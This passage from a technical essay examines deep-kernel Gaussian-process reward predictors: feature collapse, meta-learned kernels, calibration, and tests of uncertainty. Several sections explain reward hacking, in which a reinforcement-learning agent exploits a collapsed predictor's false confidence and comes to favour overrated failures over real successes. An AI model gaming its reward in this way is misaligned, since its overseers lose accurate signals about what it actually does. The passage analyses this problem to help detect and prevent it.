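The simplest version, which Wilson and colleagues also count as DKL, keeps the weights of an existing network fixed and fits the length scale, signal variance and noise variance by marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is then a more reliable guide, because the scores weren't used to choose the features. As the four-episode example showed, a kernel with one length scale also gains far less from grouping episodes by score than a trainable network does.

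The frozen networks in the 2021 experiments on faces and CIFAR-10 don't test this idea, because they had already been trained on the same labels as the GP. Salakhutdinov and Hinton's 2007 experiment with unlabelled faces is a closer test. They adjusted the features at the end, which suggests that freezing them is not always the most accurate choice.

Users can now often take ready-made features, called embeddings, from a foundation model (a large network trained on very broad data). *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits a GP on top of a frozen model that matches images with text. In a test on bird images with few training examples, the embeddings alone ranked the right text first for 53% of images, while two methods that trained neural networks on top of them did so for 6% and 7%. The GP did better than both, and did best without inducing points, though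 it was slower. The test measured retrieval rather than calibration, but it shows how much useful information a network can lose when it trains on too few examples.

*GOLLuM* (Ranković and Schwaller, 2025) provides the main evidence against always freezing the features. It uses a GP to search for high-yield chemical reactions, with a language model's embeddings of written descriptions as inputs. Each search started with 10 measurements and added 50, so the GP never had more than 60 labels. With frozen embeddings from T5, a general-purpose language model, the search found 24% of the top 5% of reactions. With a hand-designed chemical fingerprint, it found 38%. Training T5 and the GP together on the marginal likelihood raised the T5 result from 24% to 43%.

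They attribute the gain to the marginal likelihood, which draws reactions with similar yields together. The same grouping by score made accidental features attractive in the four-episode example. Here the grouping at least partly followed real chemistry, since it separated high-yield reactions that use iodides from lower-yield ones that use chlorides. The network also started from pretrained weights, and training changed only a small set of added parameters. Either could have limited overfitting, but the experiment does not show which did.

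Ranković and Schwaller also offer a way to compare frozen encoders. Across 14 fixed representations, search success correlated at 0.92 with the ratio of the learned length scale to the average distance between embeddings. A high ratio means the labels vary smoothly across the embedding. The ratio would probably be misleading for a jointly trained network, which can raise it by memorising the labels.

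### One kernel for many tasks

If experts have already scored episodes for many related tasks, a network can learn from all of them. Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels*, call their version deep kernel transfer (DKT). It maximises the sum of the log marginal likelihoods of the tasks:

$$\sum_t \log p(\mathbf{y}_t \mid X_t, \phi, \theta)$$

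Here $X_t$ and $\mathbf{y}_t$ are the inputs and labels of task $t$, $\phi$ denotes the network's weights, and $\theta$ denotes the kernel's own parameters and the noise variance. Each task has its own unknown function, but all tasks share $\phi$ and $\theta$. Training updates both, one task at a time. For a new task, the model puts the new scores into the usual GP formulas without further training.

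Patacchiola and colleagues argue that the tasks together contain enough labels to fit the shared parameters, even if each task has only a few. An accidental grouping that suits one task's labels is unlikely to help with the others. They tested this on waves of varying height and phase, with five labelled points for each new wave.

| Training | Kernel | Error within the training range | Error including points beyond it |
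|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch on each wave | Squared-exponential | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| Across many waves | Squared-exponential | 1.38 | 2.61 |
| From scratch on each wave | Spectral mixture | 2.08 | 4.11 |
| Across many waves | Spectral mixture | 0.08 | 0.10 |

*Mean squared error, averaged over three runs.*

Learning across tasks helped with both kernels, but by far the largest gain came with the spectral mixture kernel, which suits repeating patterns. A reward predictor is unlikely to have a kernel that matches its task so well.

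A second experiment predicted the tilt of a person's head from photographs. The training set had only 32 people, with 133 images each, and each task was a trajectory of head positions. DKT with a squared-exponential kernel had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.22 for the better of two pretrained networks that the researchers fine-tuned on each new task. When they covered 95% of one image, DKT still predicted a tilt close to the true one and gave it a wide error bar. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

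### Sharing the features but refitting the noise

DKT assumes that every task has the same noise, signal variance and length scale. Experts would often violate this assumption, since one might score consistently out of 10 and another erratically out of 100. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) argues that DKT underfits because it settles on compromise values for these parameters that suit no task well. The paper also agrees with Ober and colleagues that standard DKL overfits.

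Their method, ADKF-IFT, shares the network across tasks but refits the kernel parameters for each one. This requires optimisation at two levels:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_t\left[L_{\text{val}}\left(\phi, \theta_t^*(\phi)\right)\right], \qquad \theta_t^*(\phi) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\phi, \theta)$$

Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a batch of tasks and divide the labels of each into two parts.
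2. Hold the network fixed and fit the kernel parameters to the first part by marginal likelihood, which gives $\theta_t^*$.
3. Predict the second part from the first, and change the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable.

The third step has a complication. Changing the weights also changes which kernel parameters are best, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \phi} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}}{\partial \theta_t^*}\,\frac{\partial \theta_t^*}{\partial \phi}$$

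The implicit function theorem, which supplies the "IFT" in the name, gives the last factor without retracing the whole inner optimisation:

$$\frac{\partial \theta_t^*}{\partial \phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial \theta^\top}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial \phi^\top}$$

With one length scale, one signal variance and one noise variance, the matrix to invert is only 3 × 3. Standard DKL is the special case in which the tasks share nothing, and DKT is the case in which they share everything.

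The outer loss resembles the loss on held-out predictions that Achituve and colleagues tried, which failed to prevent overconfidence when used alone. But here the network has to predict labels across many tasks, and the new expert's scores never influence the network's weights.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on FS-Mol, a collection of small datasets about how strongly molecules act on particular proteins, with 4,938 training tasks. With 64 labels on each new regression task, ADKF-IFT explained 34% of the variation in the test labels, compared with 32% for DKT and 18% for a plain GP on hand-designed features. Standard DKL had a worse average rank than the plain GP at every size from 16 to 256 labels.

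ADKF-IFT's lead over DKT was statistically significant with 64 or more labels but not with 16 or 32. An expert with forty scores might therefore gain little accuracy from refitting the kernel parameters. Refitting only the kernel parameters of a DKT-trained network on each new task did not help. The benefit of refitting seems to depend on training the network to work with refitted kernels.

### Predictions on unfamiliar tasks

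Chen and colleagues also fitted GPs to several kinds of frozen features and tested them on four problems outside FS-Mol. The GPs had 32 or 64 labels, so of these experiments, this one is the most similar to learning from a small set of scored episodes.

| Features | Docking | Antibiotics | Antivirals | Solar materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed fingerprint | −1.14 | −1.67 | −4.60 | −1.09 |
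| Network pretrained on 2 million molecules without task labels | −1.53 | −2.39 | −4.80 | −2.20 |
| Network trained on many tasks without a GP | −1.99 | −3.69 | −6.40 | −7.25 |
| DKT | −1.17 | −1.60 | −4.98 | −1.03 |
| ADKF-IFT | −1.14 | −1.50 | −4.78 | −1.00 |

*Average test log-likelihood. Higher is better.*

The two networks trained without a GP did worse than the fingerprint on all four problems, so freezing a network is not enough to produce good predictive distributions. ADKF-IFT did better than the fingerprint on antibiotics and solar materials, about equally well on docking, and worse on antivirals. The fingerprint used a different kernel from the others, so the features may not explain all of these differences. The figures don't separate accuracy from calibration.

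The equivalent of a fingerprint for an episode would be a short list of measurements, such as how long the robot took and where the cup ended up. These results suggest comparing any pretrained encoder with such a list before relying on it.

The antiviral results also show that success in a search is weak evidence that a model's error bars are accurate. When Chen and colleagues used the same features to search for good antiviral molecules, both networks trained without a GP did better than ADKF-IFT, yet one of those networks had by far the worst log-likelihood on that problem. The 43% that Ranković and Schwaller achieved is weak evidence for the same reason, although they also report improved calibration.

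Performance depends on how close the new task is to the training tasks. Kinases, a class of enzymes, are the most common targets in FS-Mol's training set. On kinase tasks with 64 labels, ADKF-IFT explained 36% of the variation and the plain GP explained 16%. On six tasks about oxidoreductases, another class of enzymes, the figures were 12% and 10%. Most of the remaining classes have only one or two test tasks, too few to confirm the pattern. Patacchiola and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. They tested DKT on identifying birds from one example per species, where guessing would give 20% accuracy. DKT reached 63% when it had trained on other birds and 40% when it had trained on general photographs.

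The total amount of training data also matters. On SIDER, a benchmark of drug side effects, ADKF-IFT had an AUROC of 0.68 with 20 labels per task, while the best method without pretraining reached 0.75. Chen and colleagues attribute this to SIDER having only 1,427 compounds. On MUV, a benchmark with 93,127 compounds, ADKF-IFT reached 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the next best method without pretraining, even though MUV has fewer training tasks than SIDER. A laboratory with forty scored episodes for each of twenty earlier tasks has only 800 labels in total, which may be too few.

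### Training tasks generated from a theory

Zakirov and Tkačik avoid this shortage by generating the training tasks themselves. They study how cells in the retina respond to images, and start from the theory of efficient coding, which holds that the retina conveys as much information as possible with limited activity. They trained an artificial network under that constraint and used the visual filters it developed to create 490 synthetic tasks. Each task was to predict one filter's response to natural images.

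They learned a feature extractor from these tasks with a two-level scheme like that of Chen and colleagues, and then froze it. They fitted only a linear layer and the kernel parameters for each of 86 real cells from one mouse retina. Over a wide range of training set sizes, this model was more accurate than a plain GP or a convolutional network designed for this kind of data. Replacing the learned extractor with a random one, or removing it, made the predictions significantly worse. With eight or fewer labels, a simpler model did better because there was too little data to fit even the linear layer.

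Zakirov and Tkačik report that their method preserves epistemic uncertainty and avoids the usual overconfidence of deep kernels. After training on the full dataset of 1,452 images, it gave the test responses a higher log-probability than a plain GP did. The evidence for small datasets is limited to a plot for one well-predicted cell with 60 labels, in which the error bars narrow near the data and widen elsewhere. Zakirov and Tkačik also changed the architecture and the training procedure to prevent feature collapse, and used 350 further images to decide when to stop training, so freezing may not fully explain the results.

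A similar approach might work for rewards. An engineer could write hundreds of plausible scoring rules, based on speed, spills or the cup's final position, and apply them automatically to simulated episodes. The network would then learn features that suit many rules before it saw any of the expert's scores. This is an extrapolation from retinal cells, and the approach would fail if the expert cared about something that none of the rules measured.

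### Details that the features leave out

Suppose an expert scores an episode 1 if the robot sets down a cup with a spoon still in it, and −1 if the spoon has fallen out. The spoon covers 12 × 12 pixels of a 224 × 224 video frame, or 0.3% of the image. A video encoder pretrained to summarise whole scenes could easily omit it and give both outcomes the same features.

Suppose that ten scored episodes share those features, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. If the spoon stayed in the cup in all ten, the GP predicts 0.999 for the next such episode, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the spoon then falls out, the score is 19 standard deviations from the prediction. Refitting the kernel parameters to the ten identical scores would make this worse, because it would reduce the noise variance further.

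If the spoon fell out in five of the ten, the GP predicts 0. DKT keeps the noise variance it learned from earlier tasks, so the standard deviation is still 0.10 and every actual score is 9.5 standard deviations from the prediction. ADKF-IFT can raise the noise variance to about 1, which widens the error bar enough to cover both outcomes. But the GP has a single noise variance for all episodes, so this also widens the error bars on episodes whose features are informative.

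Learning across tasks can inherit this blind spot or create it. If no earlier expert scored the spoon, ignoring it doesn't increase the network's training loss. Patacchiola and colleagues warn that their method may give wrong estimates when its training data are biased.

While the encoder stays frozen, more scores would not help, and neither would a new layer on top, because it would receive the same features. Retraining part of the encoder could recover the missing information about the spoon, but it would also let the forty scores reshape the features again. A more cautious solution is to add a separate measurement of the spoon to the kernel's inputs. This requires someone to know that the spoon matters, which the expert can usually point out.

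## What happens to a reward predictor that is meant to flag its own ignorance?

An expert can use the error bars on predicted rewards to choose which episodes to score next, a training procedure can use them to discount uncertain rewards, and an agent can use them to explore where the predictor is least certain. If a deep kernel places a failure among the successes, the failure's error bar will be misleadingly narrow. The expert then never checks the failure, the training procedure barely discounts its reward, and the agent has little incentive to explore it.

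Researchers have tested uncertainty-aware reward models on robots and language models, and several found the uncertainty estimates useful. There appears to be no published study that measures feature collapse in a deep-kernel reward predictor, although one may exist. The consequences of collapse described here are therefore inferences from the variance formula and experiments on other kinds of data.

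### Three decisions about one episode

In the four-episode example, A and B score 1, C and D score −1, and the expert would score a fifth episode −1. Suppose the expert chooses the next episode to score by its expected information gain, which measures how much one more score should reduce the uncertainty about the episode's true value. For a GP this is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{v(x_*)}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$$

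where $v(x_*)$ is the predictive variance without noise. Suppose also that a cautious training procedure uses the predicted score minus two standard deviations as the reward, and that an exploring agent looks for the highest predicted score plus two standard deviations. The table shows how these rules treat the fifth episode under the kernels compared earlier.

| How the kernel treats the episodes | Prediction | Cautious reward | Exploration value | Information gain |
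|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unrelated | 0 ± 1.00 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| First four identical, fifth with them | 0 ± 1.12 | −2.24 | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| Grouped by score, fifth unrelated to either group | 0 ± 0.71 | −1.42 | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| Grouped by score, fifth with A and B | 0.995 ± 0.086 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

*Predictions show one standard deviation, including noise.*

The collapsed kernel in the last row gives the failure a cautious reward of 0.82, the same as a real success with those features would get. The kernel that treats all episodes as unrelated gives it −2.00. Collapse also reduces the information gain from 2.31 to 0.20, so the expert would score almost any unfamiliar episode before this one.

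The expert may not see an episode with a wide error bar either. The second row has the widest error bar, but the model attributes most of the variance to noise in the scores. The information gain is only 0.11, so this rule would rank the episode even lower than the collapsed kernel does.

### Choosing which episodes the expert scores

Accurate uncertainty estimates can help a reward model learn more from the same amount of an expert's time. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) tested this with people who taught a robot a variant of mini golf. The thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes the set-up. The targets had different scores, which only the subjects knew, and the robot did not know where the targets were. After each subject had answered 50 queries, the robot demonstrated the shot with the highest learned reward.

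A GP that chose the most informative queries had a prediction accuracy of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for both a GP with random queries and a linear reward model that chose its own queries. The subjects rated the final shots 6.9 on average for the GP that chose its queries, 5.1 for the GP with random queries and 3.4 for the linear model.

The robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the inputs to the reward function. The GP had no feature extractor that could collapse. The study shows that a GP's uncertainty can guide people well when they answer a few dozen questions and the inputs suit the kernel. A deep kernel for long recordings would have to learn suitable inputs from about as many answers.

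With a collapsed kernel, the same procedure could steer the expert away from the worst errors. Suppose 200 of 2,000 unscored episodes are failures that the network has placed with A and B because of the morning light. In each round, the expert scores the ten episodes with the widest error bars. As long as at least ten other episodes have wider error bars than these failures, the expert sees none of the 200, and the predictor keeps rating them at 0.995. A random sample of forty episodes would include at least one of the 200 more than 98% of the time.

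In this first feedback effect, false certainty prevents the expert from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Very little evidence might be enough. If the expert scored the fifth episode −1, the group with A and B would contain two scores of 1 and one of −1. At a noise ratio of 0.01, keeping that grouping would give a loss $J$ of +3.94, while moving the fifth episode to C and D would give −8.31. The marginal likelihood would therefore strongly favour a change in grouping, although the network could make that change by memorising another accidental detail.

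The error might eventually be corrected. The expert might score a different failure filmed in the morning, perhaps one selected because a moved camera made it unfamiliar to the network. Retraining on that score could stop the network from associating the light with success, and so correct its predictions for the 200 episodes too. But this depends on luck, because the rule selects episodes for unfamiliar features rather than for prediction errors. Choosing some episodes at random would give the expert another way to find the error, but would leave fewer scores for episodes with wide error bars.

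### Discounting uncertain rewards

Reinforcement learning can exploit errors in a reward model, which is called reward hacking. A common defence is to train the agent on a cautious estimate, $\mu - \beta s$, where $\mu$ is the predicted reward, $s$ is its standard deviation and $\beta$ sets the penalty for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* lists related methods for language models, including filtering out uncertain rewards and optimising for the worst case that the uncertainty allows.

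There is some evidence that these defences work. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents a model that predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, and reports that penalising uncertain rewards significantly reduced reward hacking and improved the final language model. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier Bayesian models that reduced reward hacking in best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. These results support discounting uncertain rewards when the uncertainty is informative, but the models were not deep kernels trained on a few dozen scores.

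A collapsed kernel leaves very little uncertainty to discount. In the four-episode example, the cautious reward of the misplaced failure is 0.82 with $\beta = 2$, and reducing it to its true score of −1 would require $\beta = 23$. That value would also reduce every real success with the same features to −1. No value of $\beta$ can separate the failure from those successes, because they have the same mean and standard deviation.

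The discount is meant to protect the agent, but it can favour a failure over a success. Suppose a sixth episode is a success of a new kind, and the network correctly places it far from both groups. Its cautious reward is −1.42, as in the third row of the table. The misplaced failure has a cautious reward of 0.82, so an agent trained on these rewards would prefer the failure.

Training can then amplify a rare mistake. Suppose an agent tries 10,000 ways of moving the cup, of which 10 succeed. The predictor gives high ratings to all 10 successes and to 1% of the failures, about 100 attempts. Its ratings are correct for 99% of all attempts, but about 91% of the highly rated ones are failures. If training makes all highly rated behaviour more common, the predictor's error rate on the agent's new episodes could rise from 1% towards 91%.

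This second feedback effect can combine with the first. The expert could catch the problem by scoring some of the agent's new episodes, but a rule that selects episodes with wide error bars would again skip the ones the predictor overrates. Accurate error bars would interrupt both effects, because unfamiliar failures would receive low cautious rewards and rank near the top of the expert's list.

A similar concern arises in control with models of how a system moves. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) use deep kernels to bound the probability that a controller will meet its specification. They treat lower uncertainty as an advantage of DKL because it can make the guarantees less conservative. In one illustration, they pretrained the network on 1,000 samples, then gave both DKL and an ordinary GP 100 samples for prediction. DKL was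 more accurate and less uncertain than the GP.

Reed and colleagues also warn that a poorly trained network can make the kernel underestimate uncertainty. Their guarantees assume that the system's behaviour is a sample from the GP, so a kernel that ignores an important difference between inputs could undermine the guarantee as well as the prediction. A cautious reward would have a similar problem, because a narrower error bar makes the agent less cautious whether or not the data justify the narrowing.

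### Directing exploration

An exploring agent adds a bonus to the ordinary reward so that it visits situations where it is uncertain and can learn. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses expected information gain as the bonus and proves that, under its assumptions, the bonus shrinks to zero as the agent learns how its environment works. The ordinary reward then determines the agent's behaviour.

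The paper's first experiment shows why the bonus should exclude noise. A simulated car had to escape from a valley despite random disturbances, which were stronger at high speeds and near the bottom. An agent that planned ahead using information gain as the bonus solved the task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs. When the bonus was the entropy of the prediction, which includes noise, the agent succeeded in 8 runs. With constant noise, the agent succeeded in 17 runs using information gain and 10 using entropy. These agents used ensembles of neural networks rather than deep kernels.

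A standard GP assumes the same noise everywhere, so including the noise in the error bars does not change which episodes have the widest ones. Including it would matter if an expert scored some kinds of episode less consistently than others. A model that allowed for this but treated inconsistent scores as missing knowledge could keep selecting the same ambiguous cases for the expert to score.

A second experiment tested deep kernels on a task where an agent moved along a chain of 50 states. The first state gave a reward of 0.001 and the last gave 1, so an agent that settled for the nearby reward would miss the larger one. Agents that planned with a GP, a deep kernel or an ensemble explored more efficiently than agents that received their bonuses only after acting. The GP and the deep kernel were only marginally better than the ensemble.

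The deep kernel had residual connections, dropout and a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which the researchers added to prevent feature collapse. The result shows that one carefully designed deep kernel can direct exploration in a simple environment. The researchers did not test an unconstrained deep kernel on the exploration task, so the constraint may not have been necessary.

The paper also compared models on a one-dimensional regression problem with 100 data points. A deep kernel with 20 inducing points gave better uncertainty coverage than one trained on the exact marginal likelihood. The researchers suggest that the inducing points may already prevent overconfidence, but leave this for future work. If they are right, a reward predictor might benefit from inducing points even with forty labels, when exact training takes little compute, but a single small regression problem is weak evidence for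 using them.

Collapse would reduce the bonus in exactly the situations where the agent ought to investigate. If the network gives a new episode the same features as $n$ scored ones, and these are unrelated to the rest, the information gain is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{n + s}\right)$$

where $s$ is the noise ratio. At a ratio of 0.01, the gain is 0.20 when $n$ is 2 and 0.02 when $n$ is 20. Each further score for a familiar kind of episode would therefore make the agent less likely to investigate a different kind that the network cannot distinguish from it.

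The effect also depends on the direction of the error. An exploring agent may still try behaviour that the predictor overrates, because its predicted score is high. If the expert then scores the result, that score reveals the error, much as a new measurement can correct a surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. But suppose the network places a real success with C and D. The predicted score is −0.995 and the exploration value is only −0.82, compared with 1.42 if the network had placed the episode far from both groups. The agent would avoid the behaviour, so neither the agent nor the expert would discover that it works.

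### The cost of doubting everything

A predictor can avoid false confidence by being uncertain about every new episode, but an agent can then learn little from its predictions. When the kernel treats all episodes as unrelated, every unscored episode has a cautious reward of −2.00. The known failures C and D have a higher one, −1.27, because the expert's scores have narrowed their error bars. An agent trained on these values would learn to repeat a known failure rather than try anything new.

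Giving every unscored episode the same reward resembles the cruder method of assigning zero to all unlabelled data, which Yu and colleagues often found effective. It may therefore be a tolerable fallback in some tasks, but it does not require a reward predictor. The error bars also do not help the expert choose which episodes to score, since every unscored episode has the same information gain. If each episode takes five minutes to watch, checking all 2,000 would take about 167 hours.

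*RewardUQ* takes this cost into account when it ranks reward models. The models compare two answers to the same prompt, and a prediction counts as confident if the two reward intervals do not overlap. Let $w$ be the proportion of comparisons the model gets right, $C_T$ the proportion that are both confident and right, and $C_F$ the proportion that are confident and wrong. The ranking score in the main experiments is

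$$\frac{C_T}{w + 0.2(1-w)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-w) + 0.2w}$$

A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0 if it is never confident, 0.40 if it is always confident, and 0.48 if it is confident about half of its correct predictions and none of its wrong ones. Selective confidence therefore scores best in this example, but a model that is always confident comes much closer to that score than one that never is.

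That order may not suit every use. An expert who only needs a rough ranking of old episodes may tolerate some confident mistakes, because their effect stays limited. But when an agent trains on the rewards, it can come to produce mostly one kind of overrated episode. Penalising confident errors more heavily would then be reasonable, even if the expert has to check more episodes.

### What reward learning has tested

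Much of the work on GP rewards comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The 2011 method models each state's reward with a GP that takes hand-designed features as inputs. It assumes a demonstrator is more likely to take actions with high long-term reward, and chooses the kernel parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. States with similar features get similar rewards, so the method fails if the features omit what the demonstrator cares about.

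*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* adds another GP between the original features and the reward to learn better features. Because this layer is a GP, the model can represent uncertainty about the features, which the paper says guards against overfitting. The approximation loses some of this protection because it uses single values for the noisy learned features and for the reward at the inducing points, and sets the reward's remaining variance to zero during training.

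The paper reports better results than earlier methods on simulated highway driving and two other benchmarks. This supports learning features jointly with the reward when demonstrations are few. But better rewards do not establish that the error bars are accurate, as the Energy results for DKL showed.

*RewardUQ* tests a language-model method that is closer to DKL, a Bayesian linear model on fixed embeddings. This model amounts to a GP with a linear kernel, except that it learns from comparisons and so needs an approximation. The study compared it with dropout and two kinds of ensemble, using training sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The Bayesian linear model had the highest ranking score in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks did better on one dataset.

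The choice of starting network often mattered more. Methods with fixed embeddings did much better when those embeddings came from a network already trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when they came from a general language model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. These findings support learning features from related tasks, but because the embeddings were fixed, the comparison did not test whether training them on the new labels would cause collapse.

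Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of a jointly trained network and GP in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They added SNGP's spectral normalisation and approximate GP layer to a language model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it on 6,766 pairs of answers to predict which answer in each pair people would prefer. When the GP's uncertainty exceeded a threshold, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger but slower language model. This is similar to passing doubtful episodes to an expert.

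| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random, so the uncertainty helped identify errors. There was also a benefit when training a language model, though it was smaller. With about 18% of pairs sent to the judge, the trained model won 29.8% of its comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 28.5% with random selection and 28.1% without a judge.

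Many errors still came without a warning. RM-Bench's hard comparisons test whether a model can judge content without being misled by style. With 44.1% of all pairs sent to the judge, accuracy on these comparisons was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone. If the judge's answers were the same in both cases, the preference model must have kept and misjudged at least 13.6% of the hard comparisons. Style may act like the morning light in the robot example, causing errors without making an input look unfamiliar.

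Xu and colleagues compare pairs of answers because human preferences do not determine the reward of a single answer. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged, so two reward models can assign different rewards and still rank every pair the same way. Expert scores avoid this problem because each score gives the value of one episode directly. A reward predictor trained on scores therefore has a clearer target for its uncertainty, but far fewer labels.

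The study does not show whether spectral normalisation prevented feature collapse, because it compared the SNGP model's accuracy with that of an ordinary preference model but did not test the same GP layer's uncertainty without normalisation. The network learned from a classification loss rather than the marginal likelihood, started from a pretrained language model, and trained for only two passes through the data to limit overfitting. Any of these choices could have made its uncertainty more reliable than that of a deep kernel trained from scratch on forty scores.

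## How can one test whether the uncertainty deserves trust?

An expert with forty scored episodes can check a predictor's error bars against held-out scores that were never used in training, but a few dozen scores reveal only large failures. The marginal likelihood is not a reliable test, because it was often highest for the most overconfident models. Without any new scores, the expert can also look for signs of collapse among the thousands of unscored episodes, or refit the network to see how stable its predictions are.

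### The leave-one-out shortcut

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each score from all the others, so it seems ideal when scores are scarce. For a GP it is also very cheap. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, trace the formula back to 1983. With $C = K + \sigma_n^2 I$, the prediction for episode $i$ from the other episodes has mean and variance

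$$\mu_{-i} = y_i - \frac{[C^{-1}\mathbf{y}]_i}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}, \qquad s_{-i}^2 = \frac{1}{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

One matrix inversion therefore gives all forty predictions. However, the formula removes a score only from the GP's prediction, and the kernel was still trained on all forty scores. *Leave-one-out cross-validation and error correction*, a tutorial with code in R, warns that reusing the full model's parameters makes the predictions look better than refitting would. This bias is usually small for an ordinary GP with a few parameters, but it may be larger in DKL, where the parameters include the network's weights.

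In the four-episode example, A and B score 1, C and D score −1, and the kernel groups them by score. The shortcut predicts A's score from B's almost perfectly, giving 0.990 with a standard deviation of 0.10. But the network placed A beside B because both scored 1. If the network is retrained without A's score, A has no effect on the loss, so the network could place A anywhere.

| How the prediction for A is made | Prediction | Log-density of the actual score |
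|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, with features fitted to all four scores | 0.990 ± 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Refitted, and A falls with B | 0.990 ± 0.11 | 1.24 |
| Refitted, and A falls far from the others | 0 ± 0.82 | −1.47 |
| Refitted, and A falls with C and D | −0.995 ± 0.10 | −199.4 |

*The refitted kernels group C with D and keep B separate, with a noise ratio of 0.01.*

A valid test must retrain the network each time it leaves out a score. Forty refits of 10,000 steps each need 400,000 gradients, a little under twice as many as the HMC run described earlier. Leaving out four episodes at a time would reduce this to ten refits. Skipping the retraining is much safer with a frozen network that never trained on these scores, because the test then reuses only the few kernel parameters.

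Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, points out that leave-one-out squared error ignores the predictive variances, so the test should also use log-probability.

### Leaving out whole sessions

Refitting the network without one episode can still fail to reveal a shortcut that many episodes share. If most successes happened in the morning, a network trained without one of them can still learn from the rest to associate morning light with success, and it will then use the light to predict the missing score correctly.

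Ginsbourger and Schärer warn that leave-one-out errors may poorly represent errors on new data. In their study of locating a contaminant, leaving out clusters of related observations assessed the model better than leaving out one observation at a time. Episodes cluster naturally by recording session, camera position or object. Leaving out all the morning episodes would test whether the predictor relies on the light, as long as the other sessions contain both successes and failures.

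The leave-one-out errors are also correlated with one another. In the four-episode example, the formula from Ginsbourger and Schärer gives a correlation of −0.99 between the errors for A and B, because the prediction for each is essentially the other's score. The four errors therefore amount to about two independent tests. Forty cross-validated predictions can also provide less evidence than forty fresh scores.

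### Training and held-out log-likelihood

A large gap between the log-likelihood on training scores and on held-out scores is the most direct sign of overfitting. The regression experiments by Ober and colleagues show how large the gap can be.

| Dataset | Plain GP | DKL, full batch | DKL, minibatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −0.01 | 70.27 | 1.69 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 5.78 | 0.04 |
| Power | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
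| Kin40K | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Protein | 0.02 | 1.63 | 1.03 |

*Training log-likelihood minus test log-likelihood, per example.*

On Boston, full-batch DKL's log-likelihood was 2.72 on the training data but −67.55 on the test data, a gap that would be obvious even with a few held-out scores.

The gap is less useful for choosing between models. On Kin40K, minibatch DKL had a larger gap than full-batch DKL but also a higher test log-likelihood. A predictor that has learned nothing has almost no gap. The test log-likelihood matters more, and comparing it with a plain GP's shows whether the network has helped.

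A small held-out set can miss rare errors. If the network misplaces one new episode in ten, there is a 43% chance that eight held-out episodes include none of the misplaced ones. With twenty episodes, the chance falls to 12%.

### What twenty scores can establish

Calibration is harder to measure than gross overfitting. If 19 of 20 held-out scores fall inside their 95% intervals, the observed coverage is 95%, but the true coverage could be much lower. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval to quantify this uncertainty. It contains every value of the true coverage under which the observed count would not be too improbable.

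| Held-out scores inside their 95% intervals | Plausible range for true coverage |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 63% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 38 of 40 | 83% to 99.4% |
| 190 of 200 | 91% to 97.6% |

*Each range has 95% confidence and assumes independent episodes.*

The usual formula based on the normal distribution fails here. For 19 of 20 it gives a range of 85% to 105%, and for 20 of 20 exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each. Only Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal formula, came close to their stated confidence with few questions. The Wilson interval for 19 of 20 is 76% to 99%, close to the Clopper-Pearson range.

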